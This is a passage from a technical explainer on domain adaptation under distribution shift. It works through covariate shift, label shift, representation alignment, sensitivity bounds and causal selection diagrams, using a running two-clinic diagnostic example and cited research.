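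Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which matching the inputs raises λ, the lowest combined error any single rule can achieve on the two domains, from 0 to 1. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. The rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is right about every case in both domains. Shifting the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 makes both sets run from 0 to 1 and match perfectly, but the upper half then has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. Every rule is now wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its two errors add up to 1. A rule that is right about every source case is therefore wrong about every target case.

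Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the method could learn either a good or a bad representation. Each case has two measurements, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The two measurements always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Either measurement by itself has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. A representation that keeps only the second measurement has a target error of 0, while one that keeps only the first has a target error of 100%, yet the training objective is the same for both. Covariate shift holds for the two measurements together but not for the first alone, so a representation can break a stable relation by discarding information.

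Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, add a lower bound. It involves the mismatch between the source and target labelling rules, as they appear in the representation:

target error ≥ mismatch − source error − distance between the inputs

This distance is stricter than d and does not depend on a model class. Together, the lower bound and the matching upper bound show that the target error equals the mismatch once training has brought the source error and the distance to zero. Training has then removed everything measurable, and the remaining error depends entirely on the target labels.

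Alignment guarantees errors if label proportions differ between domains. Suppose half of the first clinic's patients and 35% of the second's are sick, as the stable hypothesis implies. If the representation has the same distribution at both clinics, any rule based on it calls the same share of patients sick at both. That share cannot be both 50% and 35%, so the two error rates must total at least 15 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. They also trained DANN on four transfers between collections of handwritten and photographed digits, in which the digits occur in different proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

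Defenders of alignment can reply that it often works. A standard benchmark takes a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits and applies it to digits laid over random photographs. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results of more than 55% accuracy with source data alone, more than 80% with unlabelled target images as well, and more than 95% with target labels. Because the plain digits include no colour images, the two domains do not overlap, so alignment can succeed where reweighting is impossible. In theory, too, matching the inputs and fitting the source labels is enough if the labelling rule is the same in both domains after the transformation and the model class contains that rule, because λ is then zero.

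Johansson and colleagues then removed some of the digits from the target to test how far this success depends on the source and target having the same classes. DANN still helped when the change was small, but its advantage shrank as they removed more digits, until it did no better than a model trained on source data alone. A classifier refitted on DANN's representation with target labels did almost as well as one trained fully on the target, so the representation still contained the information needed. The problem was that the classifier fitted to the source labels was wrong for the target images, and the researchers needed target labels to discover this.

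## Which assumptions make accuracy in the target computable?

The second clinic can calculate its rule's accuracy without labels if it assumes that part of the relation between marker and disease is the same as at the first clinic. Garg and colleagues give the calculation for the two most common assumptions, covariate shift and label shift. Both calculations weight the first clinic's patients to represent the second clinic's, and the accuracy is the weighted share of patients for whom the rule is right. The two assumptions lead to different weights, so with 36% of patients testing positive, the accuracy is 83% under covariate shift and 72% under label shift.

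### Reweighting under covariate shift

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a source case with features x gets the weight

w(x) = target P(x) / source P(x)

P(y|x) is the same in both domains and cancels out, so the weight doesn't depend on the label. A positive patient at the first clinic gets a weight of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6, and a negative one gets 0.64/0.40 = 1.6. The rule was right for 450 positive and 350 negative patients, who now count as 450 × 0.6 = 270 and 350 × 1.6 = 560. The total is 830 out of 1,000, the same as under the stable hypothesis.

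Medical statisticians use the same approach for other measures of performance. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) shows that it works for many popular measures, even if the prediction model is misspecified.

The calculation needs overlap because it divides by the source share. Suppose 10% of the second clinic's patients had an "inconclusive" result that the first clinic never saw. No weighting of the first clinic's patients could represent them, so the accuracy would be uncertain by ten percentage points even if covariate shift certainly held. If the first clinic had seen one such patient in 1,000, it would hardly help, because that patient would get a weight of 100 and that patient's diagnosis alone would determine the same ten points.

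### Solving for prevalence under label shift

Under label shift the weight depends on the label instead:

w(y) = target P(y) / source P(y)

Here the numerator is unknown. As *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out, the two assumptions are not mirror images, because the target's inputs are observed and its labels are not. The clinic first has to work out how many of its patients are sick. Label shift keeps the sensitivity at 90% and the share of healthy people who test positive at 30%, so if π is the prevalence at the second clinic:

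0.36 = 0.9 × π + 0.3 × (1 − π), so π = 0.10

The weights are therefore 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 for the sick and 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 for the healthy. The rule is right for 450 × 0.2 = 90 sick patients and 350 × 1.8 = 630 healthy ones, or 720 out of 1,000.

| Per 1,000 patients at the second clinic | Positive, sick | Positive, healthy | Negative, sick | Negative, healthy | Accuracy | P(disease given positive) |
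|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 270 | 90 | 80 | 560 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Label shift | 90 | 270 | 10 | 630 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Someone who tests positive is probably sick under covariate shift but probably healthy under label shift, where the clinic would do better to ignore the marker and call everyone healthy. Both rows fit the 36%, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as whether the marker is a cause or a symptom.

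Lipton and colleagues generalise the calculation to any number of classes and any existing classifier. They tabulate how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true class in the source (its *confusion matrix*) and record how often it gives each prediction in the target. They then solve the resulting linear equations for the class weights. Besides label shift, they assume that every class in the target also occurs in the source and that the matrix is invertible. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its predictions differ enough between classes. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

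A weak classifier does make the prevalence estimate noisier. In the clinic example, the calculation divides any error in the 36% by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. With a sample of 400 patients, the 36% would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, and the prevalence estimate would have a standard error of 4 points. If the marker were positive in 40% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, the same sampling error would give the prevalence estimate a standard error of 24 points.

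Another approach is to find the class proportions that make the target inputs most likely. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this approach with the confusion matrix. A standard algorithm for it starts from the source prevalence, calculates each target patient's chance of disease, takes the average as the new prevalence, and repeats. For the second clinic, the estimates fall from 50% to 35%, 27%, 22% and eventually 10%. The 35% after one step is the prevalence that covariate shift implies, because that step still uses the first clinic's P(y|x).

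### What can unlabelled data refute?

The equation for π can have an impossible solution. Under pure label shift, the share of patients who test positive must lie between 30%, if nobody is sick, and 90%, if everybody is. If only 20% tested positive, the equation would give a prevalence of about −17%, and the clinic could reject label shift without any labels.

Software can easily hide this warning. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining a classifier, and other methods consider only non-negative weights from the start. That is sensible if a small sample produced the negative value. But if the true share were 20%, a search restricted to possible prevalences would return an estimate of zero and report an accuracy of 70%, with no sign that the assumption had failed.

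A single marker is a weak check on label shift, since any share of positive results from 0.30 to 0.90 passes. More features make the check stricter. Suppose both clinics also do a scan, which at the first clinic is positive in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and is unrelated to the marker among people with the same disease status. If label shift holds and 10% of the second clinic's patients are sick, as the marker implies, 26% should have a positive scan. If 41% do, the scan implies a prevalence of 35%, so label shift does not hold. Lipton and colleagues suggest a general version of this check, which reweights the source data by the estimated class proportions and tests whether the reweighted inputs match the target's to within sampling error.

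Data can pass this check even when label shift does not hold. Suppose that 26% of scans are positive and that every combination of marker and scan is exactly as common as label shift predicts. Covariate shift fits these data equally well. The chance of disease for each combination may be the same at both clinics, with only the mix of combinations having changed. The marker rule would then be right 79% of the time, rather than the 72% implied by label shift.

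Unlabelled target data can never contradict covariate shift as long as there is overlap. In *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, Tasche (2026) combines the source's P(y|x) with the observed target inputs, which gives a joint distribution that satisfies covariate shift and reproduces those inputs exactly. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) calls the assumption untestable. The lack of contradicting data is therefore not a reason to prefer covariate shift.

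Some assumptions can be partly tested. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) studies a learner who looks for a transformation of the features that keeps the information needed to predict the source labels, brings every target case close to some source case, and makes the same predictions correct in both domains. Labelled source data can test the first condition, and unlabelled target data can test the second. Sometimes these tests are enough to identify the right transformation, if the learner already knows that one of the candidates meets all three conditions. But only target labels can test the third condition, and the paper proves that this holds for every choice of transformations and learning algorithm.

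### Tests that bet on predictions

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, May 2026) might look like an exception, because it uses unlabelled data to test for changes in P(y|x). In its test, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bets are designed so that, if the hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence against the hypothesis, and the test remains valid whenever it is stopped.

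Each round uses a small batch of labelled cases and a larger batch of unlabelled ones. The test fits a model to the labelled cases, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones, and compares these predictions with those from simulated data in which nothing has changed. A poor model doesn't raise the rate of false alarms, but it may make real changes harder to detect.

A win by itself only shows that something in the joint distribution has changed. Tenzer and colleagues give two conditions for saying what:

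- If P(x|y) is fixed, the change must be in P(y). This is label shift, and a change in the inputs is then evidence about the labels.
- If P(x) is fixed, the change must be in P(y|x). The unlabelled inputs then look the same whether or not anything has changed, so the evidence has to come from the labelled batches, through the models fitted to them.

The method assumes these conditions without establishing them. In one application, the researchers test whether one language model answers maths questions better than another, and use a third model's answers to mark most of the work. Their conclusion depends on the third model judging both equally accurately.

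Neither condition helps the second clinic. It has no labelled batches, and its P(x) has visibly changed, which rules out the test for P(y|x). If it assumes that P(x|y) is fixed, the fall in positive tests does show that prevalence fell, but solving for π had already shown that.

### Letting more than one thing change

Real domains often differ in both their inputs and their label proportions, and several weaker assumptions allow both to change. *Factorisable joint shift* lets the weight of each case be a product a(x) × b(y), where a depends only on the features and b only on the label. It reduces to covariate shift when b = 1 and to label shift when a = 1. Tasche shows that any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

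For the clinics, weights of this form preserve the *odds ratio*. At the first clinic, the odds of disease are 3 to 1 for positive patients and 1 to 7 for negative ones, so the odds ratio is 21. It is also 21 in both rows of the table above, but flipping every label would change it to 1/21. Factorisable joint shift therefore rules out the flipped labels, but little else. The rule's accuracy could still be anywhere from 36% to 83%, depending on how many patients are sick.

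Tasche notes that target inputs alone don't determine a factorisable shift, and considers also requiring b(y) to equal the actual change in label proportions. This constraint allows label shift and some more general shifts, and it can narrow the solutions considerably. With a single yes-or-no marker, however, label shift is the only solution that meets it, so the clinic would get 72% again.

*Sparse joint shift* limits how many features can change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave. Two years after training, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others. Among customers in the same state with the same outcome, the other features are distributed as before. The label and the state have shifted together, which neither covariate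 shift nor label shift describes.

The analyst doesn't need to know in advance that the state is what changed. Chen and colleagues prove that the target inputs determine the full joint distribution if the features that didn't shift are distributed differently enough for each label. Specifically, those distributions must be linearly independent, whichever few features the analyst suspects. Allowing for a change in one unknown feature takes at least three features in total, so that enough remain unshifted.

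Extra features such as the scan can help distinguish label shift from a restricted kind of covariate shift, in which only the marker's frequency changes and the rest depends on the marker as before. Under that restricted shift, 41% of scans would be positive, compared with 26% under label shift. The same data still cannot separate label shift from covariate shift in general.

SEES, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, searches for a way to reweight the source data so that its inputs match the target's, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. On real datasets with natural shifts, it reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) later identified inconsistencies in the estimation algorithms that could prevent them from finding the best solution.

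The problem is simpler if the analyst knows which feature matters. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the disease rate change differently at each age but assumes that symptoms are equally intense among people of the same age and disease status. The clinics could then solve for the disease rate separately for each age group.

Label shift can also hold for a representation when it fails for the raw features. Handwritten digits from two collections may look different as images but have similar contours once these are extracted in a way suited to each collection. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues call this *generalised label shift* in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. They use it to repair methods like DANN, which align inputs even when the two domains have different label proportions. Their version estimates the class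 weights during training and aligns the target with the reweighted source, which improved on DANN by an average of 6.55% over 100 tasks. Generalised label shift requires the target to match the reweighted source, and this can be checked with unlabelled data. However, a match guarantees generalised label shift only under further conditions, for example that each class occupies its own region of the representation in both domains, and checking that in the target requires labels.

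### A hidden cause and its proxies

Sometimes a third factor affects both the features and the label. Suppose half of the first clinic's patients smoke, and its table splits up like this:

| Per 1,000 patients at the first clinic | Positive, sick | Positive, healthy | Negative, sick | Negative, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 400 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Non-smokers | 50 | 100 | 40 | 310 |

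The marker is positive in 90% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. If the clinics differ only in how many patients smoke, the second clinic can solve for the share of smokers just as it solved for prevalence, and gets 10%. Reweighting the two rows gives an accuracy of 74% and a 47% chance of disease after a positive test, a third answer from the same 36% positive rate. Neither standard assumption holds here, because the sensitivity has also changed, from 90% to 70%.

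*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) derives this kind of adjustment. The adjustment only requires the subgroup to be recorded in the source data, which is useful when a hospital collects sensitive demographic data for training but cannot use them later.

Subgroups that nobody recorded can also be handled if the source has two extra variables. One is a *proxy*, a noisy indication of the subgroup, such as a patient's region as a sign of income. The other is a *concept* that links the features to the label, such as a doctor's summary of whether an infection is present and how far it has spread. One can recover each subgroup's distribution from how these variables vary together, without learning which subgroup is which, and the prediction doesn't depend on knowing that. For discrete data, the features and the proxy each need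 at least as many possible values as there are subgroups, every subgroup in the target must occur in the source, and the subgroups must differ in how the concept relates to the label.

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes how to learn a function of the features and the proxy that, when averaged, gives the right prediction in every domain. The method requires concepts or several source domains, but it doesn't require reconstructing the hidden variable.

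However, the proxy has to be good enough. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drones from different manufacturers, with an inspector's rough grade as a proxy for manufacturing quality. If the inspector gives the same grade to two levels of quality, several predictors for a new manufacturer may fit the data. Rahiminasab and colleagues show that sufficiently varied source domains can narrow these to one. One of their conditions is that the groups the proxy can distinguish capture whatever affects the outcome. They acknowledge that nobody can test this directly because the groups are hidden.

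### Bounds on the accuracy

A clinic that doubts every exact assumption can still compute a range for the rule's accuracy. Suppose P(disease | marker) has risen or fallen by at most δ for each test result. The rule's chance of being right then changes by at most δ for every patient, so its overall accuracy lies within 0.83 ± δ. With δ = 0.05, that is 78% to 88%. The argument works for any number of features, as long as there is overlap.

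It is often more useful to ask how large δ must be to change a decision. A clinic that needs 80% accuracy must have reason to believe that δ is at most 0.03. But if it only wants to know whether the marker rule beats calling everyone healthy, it can tolerate any δ below 0.25, since a positive patient is then still more likely to be sick than not. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the same limit to consumer panels simulated by language models, and counts a conclusion as robust if no shift up to a plausible maximum reverses it. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) also focuses on the difference between two models.

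*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) instead limits the ratio between new and old probabilities. If each outcome's probability can rise or fall by a factor of at most 1.2, the rule's accuracy lies between 80% and 86%. A ratio limit suits rare outcomes better, because it lets a 1% risk rise only to 1.2%, whereas δ = 0.05 would let it rise to 6%.

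*Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* uses an *exponential tilt*. For a yes-or-no label, its simplest form multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor for every patient. A factor of 1 gives covariate shift, and for the second clinic a factor of 1/9 gives exactly the label-shift answer, so the tilt covers both rows of the table. The simple limit of δ covers both only if δ is at least 0.5, and the accuracy could then be anything from 33% to 100%.

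All of these ranges hold only if their limit is right. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) stresses that sensitivity analysis does not identify the actual shift, and that allowing for more shifts gives more protection but widens the intervals. Bounds can also fail because the model behind them is wrong. *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift* (2026) tested its bounds on simulated targets that violated the model in four ways, and in some of these cases the bounds missed the true value. Even then, its central estimate was two to two hundred times less biased than one that assumed covariate shift.

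### Where could δ come from?

One way to bound the factor is to use outside knowledge of the prevalence, as *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* does to set the range of its tilt. If regional health statistics suggested that between 21% and 35% of the second clinic's patients were sick, the factor would lie between 1/3 and 1, and the accuracy between 79% and 83%. P(disease | positive) could still be as low as 0.5, so the accuracy would be known much more precisely than the correlation.

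Another approach is to treat a recorded variable as missing. The first clinic could leave out age, for example, and measure how far P(disease | marker) moves when the mix of ages changes. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) uses recorded variables hidden in this way to give its sensitivity parameters a concrete scale. The result indicates how much an unrecorded factor might matter, but only if that factor is no more important than the recorded ones.

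The most ambitious proposal is to use the observed shift in people's characteristics to predict the unobserved shift in outcomes among people with the same characteristics. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. Prediction intervals that adjusted only for participants' recorded characteristics, as covariate shift assumes is sufficient, missed the results at other sites too often. But the remaining shift in outcomes was usually smaller than the shift in characteristics. Intervals that used the shift in characteristics as an upper limit on the remaining shift were reliable, and much shorter than intervals based on the worst case.

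The second clinic can't calculate δ directly from the fall from 60% to 36%, because Jin and colleagues found the pattern only after putting both shifts on a standardised scale. They also restrict their conclusion to settings like these projects, where everyone tries to follow the same procedure and the sites differ for many small, unrelated reasons. A new definition of the disease could break the pattern, as could a change in recruitment, such as from university students to middle-aged people.

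## How does a causal diagram show which correlations carry over?

The marker rule is right for 83%, 72% or 74% of the second clinic's patients, depending on what the two clinics are assumed to share. Few doctors have an opinion about whether P(x|y) is stable, but many could say whether the marker comes before the disease or results from it, and whether both clinics use the same laboratory. Causal diagrams are a way to work out what this knowledge implies about P(y|x).

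### Arrows and blocked paths

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Every variable has a *mechanism*, the process that determines its value. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, represent a mechanism as a function whose inputs are the variable's direct causes and some background factors. For example:

exposure → disease → fever

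Here the mechanism for fever might depend on the disease and on background factors such as age. The absence of an arrow from exposure to fever means that exposure makes no difference to whether a person has a fever once their disease status and background factors are fixed. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unrecorded cause.

A test called *d-separation* determines which variables must be independent if the diagram is right. One traces every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether the variables with known values block it. They can do this in two ways:

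- A known variable lies on the path, and at least one of the path's arrows leaves it. Once we know whether someone has the disease, their exposure tells us nothing more about fever.
- Two of the path's arrows meet head to head at some variable, called a *collider*, and we know neither its value nor the value of anything it affects.

If the known variables block every path, the two variables are independent given the known ones, whatever the functions behind the arrows.

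Colliders are less intuitive, because learning the value of one opens a path that was closed. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, the results of two coin tosses are independent, but if a witness reports at least one tail, a head on the first coin means the second must be a tail.

### Marking what may differ

Pearl and Bareinboim compare two domains using a *selection diagram*, which is a causal diagram with added *selection nodes*, labelled S. A selection node points at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the domains, either in its function or in the distribution of its background factors. Adding a node allows for a difference without asserting one, so it is more cautious than leaving the node out, which asserts that the domains share the mechanism. An analyst with no grounds for assuming that any mechanism is shared would have to add a node for every variable, and could then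 learn nothing about the target from the source.

The two domains must also share the diagram's arrows. Pearl and Bareinboim do not consider cases where a cause in one domain is an effect in the other.

Moving from source to target amounts to changing the value of S. With an asterisk for the target:

P*(y|x) = P(y|x, s*)

If x blocks every path between y and the selection nodes, then y is independent of S given x, and S drops out:

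P*(y|x) = P(y|x)

The correlation then carries over unchanged. If a path stays open, P(y|x) may still be the same in both domains, but the diagram doesn't guarantee it.

### The two clinics again

Suppose that the marker records an exposure that causes the disease, and that the clinics differ only in how many patients were exposed:

S → marker → disease

The only path from S to the disease runs through the marker, so conditioning on the marker blocks it. P(disease | marker) is therefore stable across domains, a situation called covariate shift.

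If the marker is a symptom and only the prevalence differs, the diagram is:

S → disease → marker

Now S points directly at the disease, and conditioning on the marker doesn't block that arrow, so P(disease | marker) can change between domains. But conditioning on the disease does block the path from S to the marker, so P(marker | disease) is stable even when P(disease) changes, which is called label shift.

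Neither conditional carries over if S points at a hidden common cause of the marker and the disease, such as smoking. One open path then leads from S to the disease without passing through the marker, and another leads from S to the marker without passing through the disease. Adding an arrow between the marker and the disease, in either direction, doesn't close these paths. Conditioning on smoking closes both, so the first clinic can still reweight its table if it recorded who smokes. If it didn't, the table and the 36% aren't enough to determine the accuracy.

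The second clinic might also use a different test kit, which puts the selection node on the symptom:

disease → marker ← S

The marker is now a collider. Knowing it opens the path between S and the disease, so P(disease | marker) can change. While the marker is unknown, the path is closed, so the prevalence must still be 50%. For 36% of patients to test positive, the new kit's sensitivity and false positive rate must add up to 72%. If it detects 72% of the sick and gives no false positives, the rule is right 86% of the time. In the opposite case, where all the patients who test positive are healthy, it is right 14% of the time.

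| What the marker is | What may differ at the second clinic | What carries over | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How many were exposed | P(disease given marker) | 83% |
| Symptom | Prevalence | P(marker given disease) | 72% |
| Shares a cause with the disease | How many smoke | P(marker and disease given smoking) | 74% |
| Symptom | Test kit | Prevalence | 14% to 86% |
| Exposure | How many were exposed and how harmful it is | Nothing | 0% to 100% |

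Predicting an effect from its causes is *causal* prediction, and predicting a cause from its effects is *anticausal* prediction. When x contains all the direct causes of y, and no hidden factor affects both, P(y|x) describes the mechanism that produces the label, and changes to other mechanisms leave it alone. In anticausal prediction, P(y|x) combines two mechanisms:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) / P(x)

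A change in either P(x|y) or P(y) will normally alter it. Much of medical diagnosis is anticausal, because doctors infer diseases from symptoms.

A model can do better in a new domain by using an effect of its label than by using only the label's causes. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which ten yes-or-no causes and one hidden factor determine the label. The hidden factor also affects a feature w, in a way that varies between domains. Another feature, z, copies the label nine times out of ten and copies w otherwise. A model that uses the causes and w is wrong at most 4% of the time in two source domains, but 49% of the time in the target. Using the causes alone gives an error of 20% in every domain. Using z works best in the target, with errors of 3% to 5% across the three domains. Its error cannot exceed 10%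 as long as the way z is generated stays the same.

### A formula that needs no target labels

Sometimes no single source distribution gives the answer, but a combination of distributions from both domains does. Pearl and Bareinboim call a quantity *transportable* if the available data determine its value uniquely in every model that fits the selection diagram. This is identifiability under the assumption that the diagram is correct. They mainly study causal effects, using observations and experiments from the source and observations from the target.

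P(y|do(x)) is the distribution of y if someone set x to the same value for everybody. In the diagram, setting x this way removes all arrows into x. P(y|do(x)) can differ from P(y|x), for example when people who choose to take a drug are sicker than those who don't. A randomised trial measures P(y|do(x)) directly.

In one of their examples, the outcome is too expensive to measure in the target. A trial shows that a drug (x) affects heart disease (y), partly by lowering cholesterol (z). Manufacturers respond by selling other products that lower cholesterol, so the drug's users now have different cholesterol levels from the people in the trial. The aim is to find out how well the drug works in this new population. In the diagram, arrows run from the drug to cholesterol, from cholesterol to heart disease, and directly from the drug to heart disease. Unrecorded factors may affect both drug use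 and heart disease. The only selection node points at cholesterol.

P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x), s*)

= sum over z of P(y|do(x), z, s*) × P(z|do(x), s*)

= sum over z of P(y|do(x), z) × P(z|do(x), s*)

= sum over z of P(y|do(x), z) × P*(z|x)

The first line sets the selection node to its target value, and the second divides patients by cholesterol level. The third drops s* from the first factor, which requires blocking two paths from S to heart disease. Knowing the cholesterol level blocks S → cholesterol → heart disease. It also opens S → cholesterol ← drug → heart disease, where cholesterol is a collider, but knowing the drug closes that path again. The last line replaces an experiment with an observation, which is valid because nothing in the diagram affects both drug use and cholesterol.

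The trial supplies the first factor of the result, and the second comes from a survey of the new population that needs to record drug use and cholesterol but not heart disease. Suppose that 80% of treated patients in the trial reached low cholesterol, and that those who did had a 5% risk of heart disease, compared with 20% for the other treated patients. The overall risk for treated patients was then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If 90% of the drug's users in the new population have low cholesterol, the formula gives an overall risk for users there of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

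The formula depends on where the selection node is, and data may not reveal this. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people have different language skills. Language skill doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. It is related to age, which does, but neither study recorded age. The trial's overall result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age but learn languages earlier, but it may need adjusting if they are older. Both explanations fit the same distribution of recorded variables.

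For causal effects there is a complete procedure, so when it finds no formula, none exists without further assumptions.

### Removing the unstable mechanisms

The formulas above use data from the target. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, instead build a predictor before seeing any data from the target, using a selection diagram to decide what to leave out of it.

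In their example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data don't include, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin for the heart. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so a selection node points at aspirin:

cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← S

Using aspirin as a feature opens this path, because aspirin is a collider on it. Using pain alone also opens it, because aspirin affects pain. Selecting only features that give a stable P(y|x) would therefore leave none, and the model would predict the same risk for everyone.

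The *surgery estimator* keeps both features. It treats each patient's aspirin use as though someone had set it from outside, which deletes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from S:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Both factors on the right are stable, and source data are enough to estimate them. Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of the others are in pain, while with aspirin the figures are 40% and 2%. A patient in pain then has a 47% chance of having cancer if they take no aspirin and a 69% chance if they do. The model uses aspirin to interpret the pain, but no longer as evidence that the patient smokes.

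When some variables are hidden, source data can't always determine such an expression. The algorithm tries different sets of features, discards those whose expression it can't compute, and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out source data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any predictor it returns is stable, and that if it returns none, no stable predictor of this type exists. They also prove that the algorithm succeeds in strictly more cases than choosing a stable set of features.

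A stable predictor can still be wrong in the target domain. If the marker is a symptom and prevalence may differ, the surgery estimator has to drop P(disease) and use only how often the marker is positive in sick and healthy patients. It therefore gives a positive patient a disease probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 at every clinic, although under label shift the true probability at the second clinic is 0.25. A clinic that knows its own share of positive tests can make a better estimate.

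*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) marks individual arrows, or *edges*, instead of using selection nodes. An edge is unstable if its effect may change between domains. For example, a model of deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital had been sending them straight to intensive care. The edge from asthma to intensive care is unstable, and a model that relies on it would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide whom to admit.

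A predictive distribution is stable if the label's own mechanism is stable and no open path from the features to the label contains an unstable edge. There are three ways to disable such an edge:

- Choosing which features to condition on can block the path, but it may block useful paths as well.
- An intervention, as in the surgery estimator, deletes all the arrows into a variable, including any stable ones.
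- A counterfactual can delete a single arrow. In a linear model, this means subtracting one cause's contribution from a feature and keeping the rest.

The more precise methods retain more information but require more assumptions. Counterfactuals, for instance, require assumptions about the form of the functions. Disabling an edge also makes predictions less accurate when the new domain differs little from the source. In the linear examples, the stable predictor has the same error in every domain, while an ordinary one does better near the source and much worse far from it.

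### When the diagram leaves the accuracy open

With a new test kit, the second clinic's accuracy could be anywhere between 14% and 86%. Jalaldoust and colleagues call calculating such limits *partial transportability*. They look for the highest target error among all models that reproduce the source data and fit the selection diagram.

For variables with a few possible values, this search is finite. If x and y are both yes-or-no variables, y can respond to x in only four ways: it is always yes, always no, the same as x, or the opposite of x. Any mechanism for y is a mixture of these four. Where the diagram has no selection node, the source and target mixtures must be equal. Otherwise the target's mixture can differ from the source's, and an optimiser searches for the values that make the error as large as possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting limit is the tightest that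 the data and diagram allow. For larger problems they represent the mechanisms with neural networks, so the computed limits are estimates.

Their main worked example uses images of handwritten digits. The label records whether a digit is five or more, with some errors, and each image is red or green depending on the label. Red goes with "five or more", and colour and label match 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other. The only selection nodes point at colour, so:

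P*(image, y) = P(y) × sum over colours c of P*(c|y) × P(image | c, y)

The source domains determine everything here except P*(c|y), the distribution of colour given the label in the target domain. Suppose that a classifier misclassifies 5% of images whose colour matches their label and 90% of the others. Its error is 13.5% in the first source domain, 22% in the second, and 90% in a target domain where the colours never match. Jalaldoust and colleagues estimated a worst-case error of about 95% for a classifier trained in the usual way on both source domains. A classifier that saw only grey versions of the images had a worst-case error of 25%.

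The search also helps train better classifiers. Each round finds the worst target for the current classifier, generates images from it, and retrains the classifier on all the images generated so far. In the digits example, the classifier first learned to rely on colour. The search then found a target with the colours reversed, and after training on both targets the classifier ignored colour and reached a worst-case error of about 25%.

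A selection node places no limit on how far a mechanism can change, so the bounds may be too wide to be useful. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on the size of the change, like the δ that bounded the change in P(disease | marker). This gives an interval for the target quantity even when no exact formula exists or there is no target data. In the paper's tests, the intervals contained the true value when the limit was large enough to cover the actual shift.

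### Unlabelled images and two diagrams

Jalaldoust and colleagues assume no target data at all. With unlabelled target images, the digits diagram can give much more than a bound. Suppose that in the first source domain a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time, so 70% of the digits from five up are red, as are 30% of the lower ones. In the target, these two figures have swapped. If only the colouring mechanism can change, then:

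0.75 × P*(red | label "five or more") + 0.25 × P*(red | label "under five") = 0.30

0.25 × P*(red | label "five or more") + 0.75 × P*(red | label "under five") = 0.70

The solution is 10% and 90%, so the correlation between colour and label has reversed. The analyst found this without any target labels.

But suppose instead that the selection node belongs on the label. The colouring mechanism is the same as in the source, and the people who assign the labels have swapped their meanings. Then 25% of the digits from five up have the label "five or more", and the share of them that are red is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%. For the lower digits it is 70%. The two explanations predict exactly the same images:

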